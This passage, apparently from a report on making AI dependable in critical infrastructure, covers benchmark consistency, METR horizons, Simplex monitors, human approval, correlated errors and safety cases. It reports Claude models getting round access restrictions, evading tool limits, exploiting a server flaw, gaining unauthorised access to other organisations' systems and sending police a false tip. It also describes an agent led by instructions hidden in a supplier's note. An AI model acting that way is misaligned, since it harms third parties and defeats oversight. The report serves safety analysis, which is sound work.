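| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

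The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

In each group of four, nearly every model got at least one question right, so it had some of the ability needed. Failing one question hardly predicted failing its variations. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a question correctly on all four tries. If its failures had been independent across the four questions, it would have been right all 16 times in 77.4% of groups, close to the actual 80.5%. An operator who tests an agent on one version of a procedure therefore learns less than expected about how it will handle a slightly different version.

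On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions where its answer varied. Repeating a question can reveal varying answers but not consistent errors. Using another company's model may not help either. In one group of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variation.

Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text and calculation than with pictures. This weakness matters where a plant would use AI to read gauges through a camera or follow lines on a wiring diagram. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle and overlooked what the researchers had changed. A control-room assistant that made this mistake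 might give the standard switching procedure for a substation that a crew had just rewired.

The results do not give a failure rate for ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Such a test also could not establish the failure rates that infrastructure needs. With 136 independent groups, even a perfect score would show only that a model fails in fewer than about 2% of groups like these. Grading errors are a further limit, because an AI model marked the answers and a later audit suggested that about 0.3% of all answers might have been right but marked wrong. That is 30 times a failure rate of one in 10,000.

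### METR's time horizon

The most quoted figure for AI progress is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A 24-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that would take a person 24 hours, not that it can work unsupervised for 24 hours.

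The horizon is a good measure of how difficult a task a model can manage. It was never meant to show how short a task has to be before the model almost never fails. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that the horizon for 80% success was about five times shorter than for 50%. The curve has the form

success / failure = (*h* / *t*)^*b*

where *h* is the 50% horizon, *t* is the length of the task and *b* sets the steepness. At 80% success, the left side is 4 and *h*/*t* is 5, so *b* is about 0.86.

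For a model with a 24-hour horizon, this curve gives 80% success on tasks of 4.8 hours, 99% on tasks of seven minutes and 99.99% on tasks of two seconds. The last figure is not a credible forecast, since METR's tests contain far too few short tasks to measure such rare failures. But it shows how far a model with a day-long horizon is from failing only once in 10,000 attempts.

On the same curve, each doubling of the horizon cuts the failure rate on short tasks by about 45%, so reducing it from 1% to 0.01% would take almost eight doublings. That could happen within a few years if horizons keep growing fast. But the model's reliability on tasks unlike those in the test would still be unknown, and METR's tasks provide little evidence about those that involve pumps, patients or incomplete readings. The horizon is also calculated by counting all failures equally, whether the model gives up or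 wipes a disk.

### Unintended actions on real websites

Some failures happen because nobody thought to forbid an action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done, with no attacker involved. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools, and submitted sensitive forms.

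One of those forms was for sending the police tips, on a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was choosing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it filled in the form and wrote that it might have information about a case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the message mentioned seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave no description. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the site recorded the tip as spam and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them.

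Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A tester who checked only whether Claude had followed these instructions might have counted the task as a success.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. At a utility, an agent told to restart a pump might find that a safety lock prevents this and look for another command with the same effect. More capable agents find more of these workarounds, so an agent could complete more of its tasks and become more dangerous at the same time.

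Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring catches these cases. The company had already found four more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In those tests, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

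Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 records missed a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found the fourth incident in those tests, then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because in most of those records the model had no opportunity to do such harm. An operator would need to know how often an agent had the opportunity and how often it then did the harm.

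### A research agenda for measurement

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) and the 2025 report of a US National Science Foundation workshop on the "Science of Safe AI" call for research that could close some of these gaps. This research includes better specifications, test design, uncertainty estimates, detection of unfamiliar inputs and data from the field.

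A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. A pump controller's specification might require it to keep the pressure between three and six bar. Nobody can write an equally precise rule for good advice in a control room. Researchers can still specify parts of it, such as that the assistant must never recommend energising a line while a crew is working on it. Such a list can easily omit something, as the police tip shows.

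Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on unfamiliar conditions. In the forecasting example, 30,000 randomly chosen hours include only about 30 unfamiliar ones. A model that fails in one of every 50 unfamiliar hours would probably make no errors or one in that sample. If testers instead simulate 3,000 unfamiliar hours, the same model should make about 60 errors, enough to reveal the problem. If a model makes no errors in those hours, its failure rate in such conditions is below about 0.1%. If these conditions later become 20 times more common, the operator can recalculate the overall risk without repeating the test. However, this method requires testers to anticipate the unfamiliar conditions and simulate them realistically.

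A good uncertainty estimate helps a grid operator prepare for forecasting errors it cannot prevent. A model can forecast tomorrow's electricity demand as a range meant to contain the true value 99% of the time, and the operator can keep enough generators ready for the top of the range. Existing statistical methods can guarantee such a percentage on average, provided that future hours resemble past ones. But the range could still miss for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours, and those hours could all fall in the four hottest days. Researchers therefore want estimates that hold in dangerous conditions as well as on average.

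Detecting unfamiliar inputs would let a model hand over to a person before it makes a mistake. If 2% of hours are unfamiliar and a detector catches 90% of them, the forecasting model's dangerous errors fall from 41 per 100,000 hours to about 5, as long as the person who takes over makes none. The detector is hard to test because it must recognise situations nobody has examples of. Testers can hold back some known situations, such as every heatwave, train the model without them and see whether the detector reacts. This gives useful evidence, but a detector that passes may still miss other kinds of unfamiliar situation.

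Only field data provide evidence about conditions that nobody foresaw. If 100 utilities ran the same version of a model for a year and reported every dangerous error, they would accumulate 876,000 hours of operation. With no errors, and if the sites were independent, the failure rate would be below about one in 290,000 hours. This figure depends on complete reporting, including near misses that staff corrected in time. Littlewood and Strigini called the failure to collect such records for ordinary software an important missed opportunity. For example, they could find no data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

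With today's methods, an operator with good records can reasonably show that a narrow, unchanging forecasting model fails less than once in a few thousand hours, provided the future resembles those records. Much less evidence would support the same claim about a general-purpose agent that carries out long tasks and changes every few months. Nobody can show that either system fails as rarely as once in a billion hours. How much a service can safely rely on such a system therefore depends on the safeguards around it, such as monitors and independent backups.

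### The comparison with human operators

People fail too, and control-room operators are not tested for 30,000 hours before their first shift. Requiring proof from AI that is not required from people could keep a dangerous arrangement in place. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about surgery in 1993. If surgeons often make a certain mistake, a moderately dependable robot would reduce the risk to patients, even if nobody could show that it was extremely reliable.

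The people who took *Humanity's First Exam* did worse than the best models on a single try. Four people, with only pen and paper, answered each of the 136 original questions and were right 90.8% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because Kelly and colleagues had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four got right. The researchers did not measure how consistently one person answers variations of the same question, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

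People and models also made different mistakes. In a larger set of questions, people were weakest at logic and calculation and strongest with pictures, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Replacing a person with a model may therefore reduce errors overall but introduce some that existing procedures were not designed to catch. For example, a plant usually has a second person check a long calculation, but seldom has anyone check a colleague's count of four valves.

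A fair comparison would test the whole existing arrangement, including its alarms, checklists and second opinions, against the same arrangement with AI in it. Both would handle the same cases with the same information, time and definition of failure. The comparison would weight failures by the harm they cause and include failures that affect many sites at once. It should also run long enough to show whether staff stop checking the AI's work.

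How much testing an AI system needs depends on the existing failure rate. If operators make a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 decisions, 3,000 decisions without one would show that the system is at least as good. If they make one in 100,000, it would take 300,000. AI therefore needs the least testing in jobs that people do badly, which are also the jobs where it can help most.

Operators can learn more from a limited number of cases by running the AI alongside the staff without letting it act. Suppose the two agree on 9,800 of 10,000 decisions. Experts can then find out which is better by judging only the other 200, without knowing which answers came from the AI. If they prefer the AI's answer in 130 cases and the staff's in 70, the AI is very probably right more often. But the operator should read those 70 cases before deciding whether to let the AI act alone. Its better total would not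 justify doing so if its answers in five of them would have blacked out a city.

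## Can a dependable system be built around an undependable model?

Engineers routinely build dependable systems from parts that fail. An airliner can land after losing an engine because its designers assumed that engines would sometimes fail. An operator can likewise assume that an AI model will sometimes be wrong or under an attacker's control, and arrange the rest of the system so that these failures do little harm.

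### Bounded deployment

The simplest approach is to let the model do very little. Thapa and colleagues define bounded deployment as deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it can cause. They think it should be the default for any high-risk or irreversible action.

Suppose a water company wants an AI agent to adjust a pump's speed to save electricity. If the company gives the agent the pump controller's password, the agent can do anything an engineer can, including switching off alarms. Under bounded deployment, the agent sends requests to a small, ordinary program instead of receiving the password. The program only lets the agent change one pump's speed, at most once a minute, to between 40% and 80% of the maximum. It records earlier speeds so that an engineer can restore them, and it has no connection to the company's other plants. An attacker who hijacks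 the agent can then only change that pump's speed within that range.

Restoring a pump's old speed will not put back water that has overflowed a tank. Engineers therefore have to identify which of the agent's actions have physical effects that cannot be reversed, and require a person's approval for those.

Specialists rate this kind of work highly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked AI security tasks by importance and placed permission frameworks for AI agents third and formal verification of security properties ninth. One author helped found a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the ranking came from the experts.

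Limits on single actions can fail to prevent a harmful combination of actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of an agent that is allowed to send summary totals, but not raw invoices, to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a check of that step alone would find nothing wrong. In a plant, an agent allowed to close either of two valves for maintenance could cut off supply to a district by closing both.

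Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where the contents of each file came from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of test runs that ended in a forbidden result fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A similar monitor could track the valves, but only if an engineer had anticipated the dangerous combination.

### A simple controller that takes over

Fixed permissions also cannot adapt to changing conditions. A pump speed of 80% may be right at breakfast time but burst a pipe at three in the morning, when hardly anyone is using water. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, developed a design called Simplex that deals with this problem. Sha (2001) summed up its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity".

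A sorting program shows how a dependable system can be built around an undependable part. A complicated, fast program sorts a list, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the list again, so the final result is always right, however many mistakes the fast program makes.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes Simplex for a machine as having three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which one is in control. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of the simple controller and the features of the high-performance one.

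Suppose the pressure in a water main has to stay between 3 and 6 bar. The AI sets the pump's speed using demand forecasts and electricity prices. The safe controller uses only the pressure, speeding the pump up when it is below 4.5 bar and slowing it down when it is above. This wastes some electricity, but the controller is simple enough for an engineer to analyse completely.

The monitor has to act before the pressure reaches 6 bar, because the pressure will go on rising for a few seconds. Let *r* be the fastest possible rise, *T* the time between checks, *d* the time the safe controller needs to stop the rise and *e* the largest error in the gauge. The monitor should switch when the gauge reads

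6 − *r*(*T* + *d*) − *e*

Stopping a pump abruptly can send a damaging pressure wave through the pipe, so the safe controller slows it over four seconds. If the pressure can rise by 0.1 bar a second, the monitor checks every second, and the gauge is accurate to within 0.1 bar, the switching point is 6 − 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 = 5.4 bar. In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 5.4 when the true pressure is 5.5. A second later, the pressure is 5.6 and the safe controller takes over. After four more seconds, the rise stops at 6.0.

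The same calculation gives the lower switching point. If the pressure can fall by at most 0.08 bar a second, the safe controller has to take over at 3 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.1 = 3.5 bar. The AI therefore has control between 3.5 and 5.4 bar.

The pressure stays within its limits however the AI chooses the speed, even if it chooses at random or an attacker chooses for it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, and does not have to do the AI's job.

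*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies the switching rule as the hardest part. A fixed limit of 5.4 bar interrupts the AI even when the pressure is barely rising. A better monitor examines each command before the pump receives it and calculates every pressure that could follow. If a command can raise the pressure by no more than 0.02 bar a second, the AI can safely stay in control at 5.7 bar. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a monitor on a detailed model of a small power grid. The simulated grid stayed safe even when attackers manipulated the inputs to the neural network controlling it. The monitor took over only shortly before a violation became unavoidable.

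Even the safe controller can be hard to prove safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced proof in advance with checks made while the system runs. They showed that neural networks could keep a group of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

Engineers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. In traditional Simplex, the safe controller stays in charge for good once it takes over, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version returns control to the AI and retrains it on what went wrong. The water company might wait until the pressure has stayed between 4 and 5 bar for ten minutes, since otherwise control could keep switching back and forth.

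The guarantee holds only if the figures behind it are right. If a valve slams shut, the pressure may jump much faster than 0.1 bar a second. If firefighters open several hydrants, demand may exceed what the pump can deliver, and no controller could hold 3 bar. If the gauge sticks at 4.5 bar, the monitor will never act. The AI reads the same gauge, so it may keep the pump running too fast.

### Human approval and automation bias

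Simplex needs a quantity to measure and a safe action to fall back on. A control-room assistant that recommends switching actions in words provides neither, so operators usually rely on a person to approve its recommendations. The weakness is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

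Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so the size of the effect may be different in hospitals.

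Showing people the AI's reasons may not help much. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work.

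Approving an agent's actions one by one is especially tedious. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. But Hyrax, a software blog, relays the results of a test in which people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic was arguing for less manual approval when it published this comparison, and results from programmers may not apply to control-room operators, but such a large drop in detection within one session is hard to dismiss.

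People also often cannot tell when they have checked badly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write programs with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code which still passed the checks provided. The participants repaired 28 of the 71 hidden faults. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. A visible failure made them more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between.

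Better approval screens can help people reject an agent's unsafe requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject requests from an agent. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the unsafe ones. A full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%, and a screen that also explained the combined effect of the agent's actions reduced it to 24.2%. The difference between the log and the final screen could be due to chance. But the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests.

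Human review may work better when people are asked for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports Microsoft's view that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to a person. It also notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to deliberately wear reviewers down with requests. According to Hyrax, the users who approve 97% of single requests reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. A water company could have an engineer approve the night's pumping schedule once instead of approving 400 changes of speed. It could also include a few deliberately bad schedules to measure how many the engineer catches.

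Some decisions leave no time for a person to approve them. At 0.1 bar a second, the pressure in the main rises from 5 bar to 6 in ten seconds, before an operator could finish reading the alarm.

### Two systems that fail together

Operators can also install two systems so that one works when the other fails. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01% of the time. In practice some causes, such as a flood or a shared design mistake, disable both. Nuclear engineers allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, in which *β* is the share of each system's failures that come from a shared cause. If each system fails with probability *p*, the chance that both fail is

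*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

With *p* = 1% and *β* = 10%, this is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times the figure for independent systems.

| Arrangement | Chance that all fail together |
|---|---|
| Two independent systems, each failing 1% of the time | 0.010% |
| Two systems, 10% of failures shared | 0.108% |
| Three systems, 10% of failures shared | 0.100% |
| Two systems, 5% of failures shared | 0.059% |
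| Two systems that each fail 0.1% of the time, 10% of failures shared | 0.010% |

A third system adds almost nothing, because the shared cause disables it too. The money would be better spent on reducing the shared causes or improving each system.

Programs tend to fail on the same inputs even when different people write them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile, all to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran the versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on 1,255 of them, about ten times as many as independence would predict. Some cases were harder, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones. Using separate versions still helped, but much less than multiplying their failure rates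 would suggest.

AI models have more in common than those students did, because companies train them by similar methods on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, most with nine wrong answers, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

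The 60% measures how well one model can check another. It is not a value of *β*, because it does not show how often two models are wrong at the same time. Suppose an operator asks two models the same questions and calls an engineer whenever they disagree, and both models are wrong at the same time on 1% of questions. If their wrong answers were random, they would agree on a wrong answer on 0.33% of questions, and the operator would not call the engineer. With 60% agreement, this happens on 0.6% of questions.

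Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that trend has continued, a second model has become a less useful safeguard as models have improved. There is little newer evidence apart from the shared mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam*. Engineers estimate *β* for valves and relays from failure records, but no operator yet has such records for two AI models.

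Sha likewise questioned the belief that different versions of a program make a system robust. A fixed budget spread over three versions leaves less money to check each one. For the water main, a spring-loaded relief valve that opens at 6 bar is a better backup for the AI than a second AI. Neglected maintenance could disable both the AI and the valve, but a software update or misleading document would not affect the valve.

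### How a shared model can spread a failure

Common-cause failures can also spread from one industry to another. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO treat this spread as one of five kinds of risk in their proposed framework. They screened 250 publications and other records, kept 226, and coded them against 50 questions, ten for each kind of risk. They then merged the questions into 21 categories. A source could count towards several kinds of risk.

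| Kind of risk | What it covers | Sources | What research assumes and operators lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | New abilities that AI gives attackers and defenders | 157 | Quick reactions, without waiting for people to check and approve |
| Infiltration pathways | Ways in through data, models and suppliers | 65 | Models and data that they can inspect |
| Cross-system propagation | Failures that spread through shared models, data and automated decisions | 23 | A system with clear boundaries |
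| Control authority | Whether people can still step in | 40 | Oversight that works as designed |
| Response capacity | Whether an organisation can detect, contain and recover from a failure | 35 | Expert staff and mature tools |

Only about a tenth of the sources deal with failures that spread between systems. The counts measure what people have written about, not how often each problem occurs. Thapa and colleagues say that evidence on these failures is sparse, partly because the spread is hard to observe, and that their coding involved judgement.

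In an invented example, an electricity company, a water company and a hospital all plan maintenance with software built on one vendor's model. After an update, the model misreads the dates in some inspection records, so overdue equipment appears to have been inspected recently. The electricity company puts off work on a substation, the water company on a pumping station's standby generator, and the hospital on the pump for its emergency water tank. Weeks later, the substation fails and the pumping station loses power. Its standby generator does not start, so the hospital loses its mains water, and the pump for the emergency tank fails too.

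Each organisation had a supposedly independent backup, but the model gave all the backups a common cause of failure. An outage of the vendor's cloud service would also affect all three at once, but staff would notice immediately and could go back to paper schedules. Wrong dates are more dangerous because everything appears to be working.

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would be useful to such operators:

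1. Detection-to-containment latency is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until somebody has confirmed that it is under control. The pump's monitor needs about five seconds, whereas the wrong dates went unnoticed for weeks.
2. Explainability has to help staff decide whether to accept a recommendation. Showing the original inspection record beside it would have exposed the error.
3. Adversarial robustness means withstanding several kinds of attack in combination, not one at a time.
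4. Supply-chain risk mitigation includes knowing which systems use which version of a model, and being able to restore the previous version quickly.
5. Incident response has to cover the model, its data and its permissions, so that staff can isolate them, preserve evidence and contact the vendor.

The criteria have no thresholds, so each operator has to decide how fast or how robust is good enough. But they show that much of the work of making a system dependable is done outside the model. All three organisations could have limited the damage by installing the update on different dates, or by keeping one backup on an ordinary calendar.

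### The safety case

An operator also has to persuade somebody, often a regulator, that its safeguards are good enough. It can do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British law has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people.

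For the water main, the overall claim might be that the AI will cause the pressure to leave its limits less than once in 50 years. Two smaller claims support it. The AI triggers a takeover no more than 12 times a year, and no more than one takeover in 1,000 fails. Together they imply at most 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 failures a year, or about one in 83 years.

Operating records would provide the evidence for 12 takeovers a year. To test how often takeovers fail, engineers could run 3,000 of them on a test rig, which would take three weeks at ten minutes each. If none failed, the 3/*n* rule would support a failure rate below one in 1,000. The case would also list its assumptions, such as the fastest rise in pressure and the accuracy of the gauge, with evidence for each. Nobody has to explain how the AI chooses a speed. When the vendor replaces the model, the company has to check again how often takeovers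 occur, but the tests of the safe controller remain valid.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. An operator should pay someone independent to look for flaws in the safety case, even if its AI has worked well for several years.

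### Safeguarded AI and mathematical proof

A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence than results from a test rig. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, has put £59 million into its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The programme's approach comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) and combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. For the water main, the world model would describe how fast the pressure can change, the specification would be the range from 3 to 6 bar, and the verifier would check a proof that the controller keeps the pressure within this range in the model.

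ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally planned to show that advanced AI could help run things like a power grid under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. ARIA therefore dropped its plan to develop specialised AI and moved £18 million into tools that any AI can use to write proofs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

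The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects sharing £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first round will finish as scheduled. Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control as the first demonstration.

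The programme set out to prove that AI could safely control physical systems, but for now it mostly uses AI to prove properties of software and hardware. This is useful and has a good precedent. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. Physical systems remain a later goal. For these, the thesis describes essentially the Simplex design, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, and a proof that covers all three together.

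The main objection is that a proof about a model of the world may not hold in the world itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach has only moved the problem "around a bit", since somebody must still show that the world model matches reality. He also thinks even small language models have far too many weights for today's verification tools. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson is similarly sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

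Ammann replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model does not have to be exact. It can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting the temperature, and a proof based on that limit is valid as long as the temperature stays below it. One of the 2024 paper's co-authors added in the comments that nobody needs to verify the neural network itself, because a gatekeeper can check each proposed action before it takes effect. Critics there doubted that anyone could find limits that were both true and useful for harder problems, and one asked what such a model of human psychology would look like.

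Both sides have a point, but about different systems. Engineers can measure how fast the pressure in a main rises and add a generous margin, so a proof for the pump would be meaningful unless a valve closed suddenly. For an assistant that advises a tired operator, the world model would have to cover the grid, the documents and the operator's judgement, and nobody knows how to set reliable limits on that judgement. Ammann expects that as AI takes over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully.

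### Where the model's own quality still matters

Even in a well-designed pump system, the AI's quality still matters. If a worse model triggered a takeover every day instead of once a month, the same takeover system would fail about once in 2.7 years instead of once in 83. An attacker who controlled the AI could force takeovers, and after 1,000 of them the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%. The company should therefore lock the AI out after a few takeovers in one day, until an engineer has investigated. If the AI were locked out every week, however, it would save little electricity.

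The AI can also do harm without leaving its permitted range. It could swing the pressure between 3.5 and 5.4 bar a hundred times a day, which would wear out the pump and weaken old pipes. Engineers can add a rule against this and each similar problem they notice, but every rule restricts the AI further, until it does no better than the simple controller.

System design helps least when the model only gives advice. It can prevent the control-room assistant from opening a circuit breaker, but it can't make the assistant's diagnosis correct. Suppose that one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous and that operators approve 24% of the dangerous ones, the best result Hossain and colleagues obtained. Operators would then approve a dangerous recommendation about once in every 4,000 recommendations. Reducing that to one in 10,000 with the same operators would require a model that gives dangerous advice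 less than half as often.

A dependable system is therefore easiest to build around an undependable model when an instrument shows the danger in time and a simple action removes it. The action can be manual, as it was in Ukraine, if the company keeps enough trained crews.

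## How should research money be divided between the two tasks?

Relief valves, backup controllers and trained crews limit the harm a bad model can do, but they do not improve the model or repair the old software around it. Both jobs need research, and a funder with a fixed budget has to divide the money between them. Two groups of researchers have asked experts to rank possible projects. The rankings can help a funder choose between ways of securing AI, but they are little help in deciding how much to spend on AI for defence.

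### A survey of 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published the first ranking in May 2025. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew well. Only 53 did, and they rated about five areas each.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses). The tractability statement was that a further $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, which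 they call promise.

The top area was forecasting which new abilities models will gain as they grow. Its score was

5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25

Only three people had rated the area's importance, and four had rated its tractability. If one of the three had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have scored 19.83 and come third. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas because they had too few ratings. Two of the 15 areas they listed as most promising also scored below the minimum of 4 that the team had set for tractability.

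A few results are based on more ratings. Research on finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has tested for scored 18.59, based on ratings from sixteen people. Tools for monitoring AI agents, which would be directly useful to a utility, scored 19.70, based on nine. But respondents chose which areas to rate, so many probably rated their own field. All but one found at least one area both important and tractable, as you would expect if they were judging their own work.

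The scores also measure agreement, not the size of the benefit. A researcher who is certain that one area would prevent a hundred deaths may answer 5, and so may a researcher who is certain that another area would prevent a million. An area that scores 20 is therefore not necessarily twice as good an investment as one that scores 10.

The survey's most useful finding for a large funder may be a group of eight areas that respondents thought important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Six are security engineering:

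- controlling access to models
- securing their supply chains
- protecting weights and encryption keys
- confidential computing
- detecting modified models or poisoned data
- stopping a model from copying itself out of its owner's computers

The other two concern how models reason and how to find out what they know. Access control has the largest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. (The full results list a ninth area, a method of using weaker AI systems to train stronger ones.)

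Such projects are expensive partly because they need hardware, software and machine learning specialists to work together. A low tractability score means that respondents doubted $10 million would be enough, but they were not asked about $100 million. A government that funded only the projects ranked highest for promise would miss work that probably only a government can afford. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger security engineering programmes lasting two to five years.

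The survey covered only technical work on or around AI models, so it left out AI for defence. Two of its top ten areas concern AI's hacking abilities, but they involve measuring the threat rather than using AI to counter it. The survey also closed on 4 March 2025, so its ratings date from the winter of 2024–25. Some of the work may have become cheaper since then, because AI can now write proofs for whole software libraries.

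### The rankings in *AI Security Priorities*

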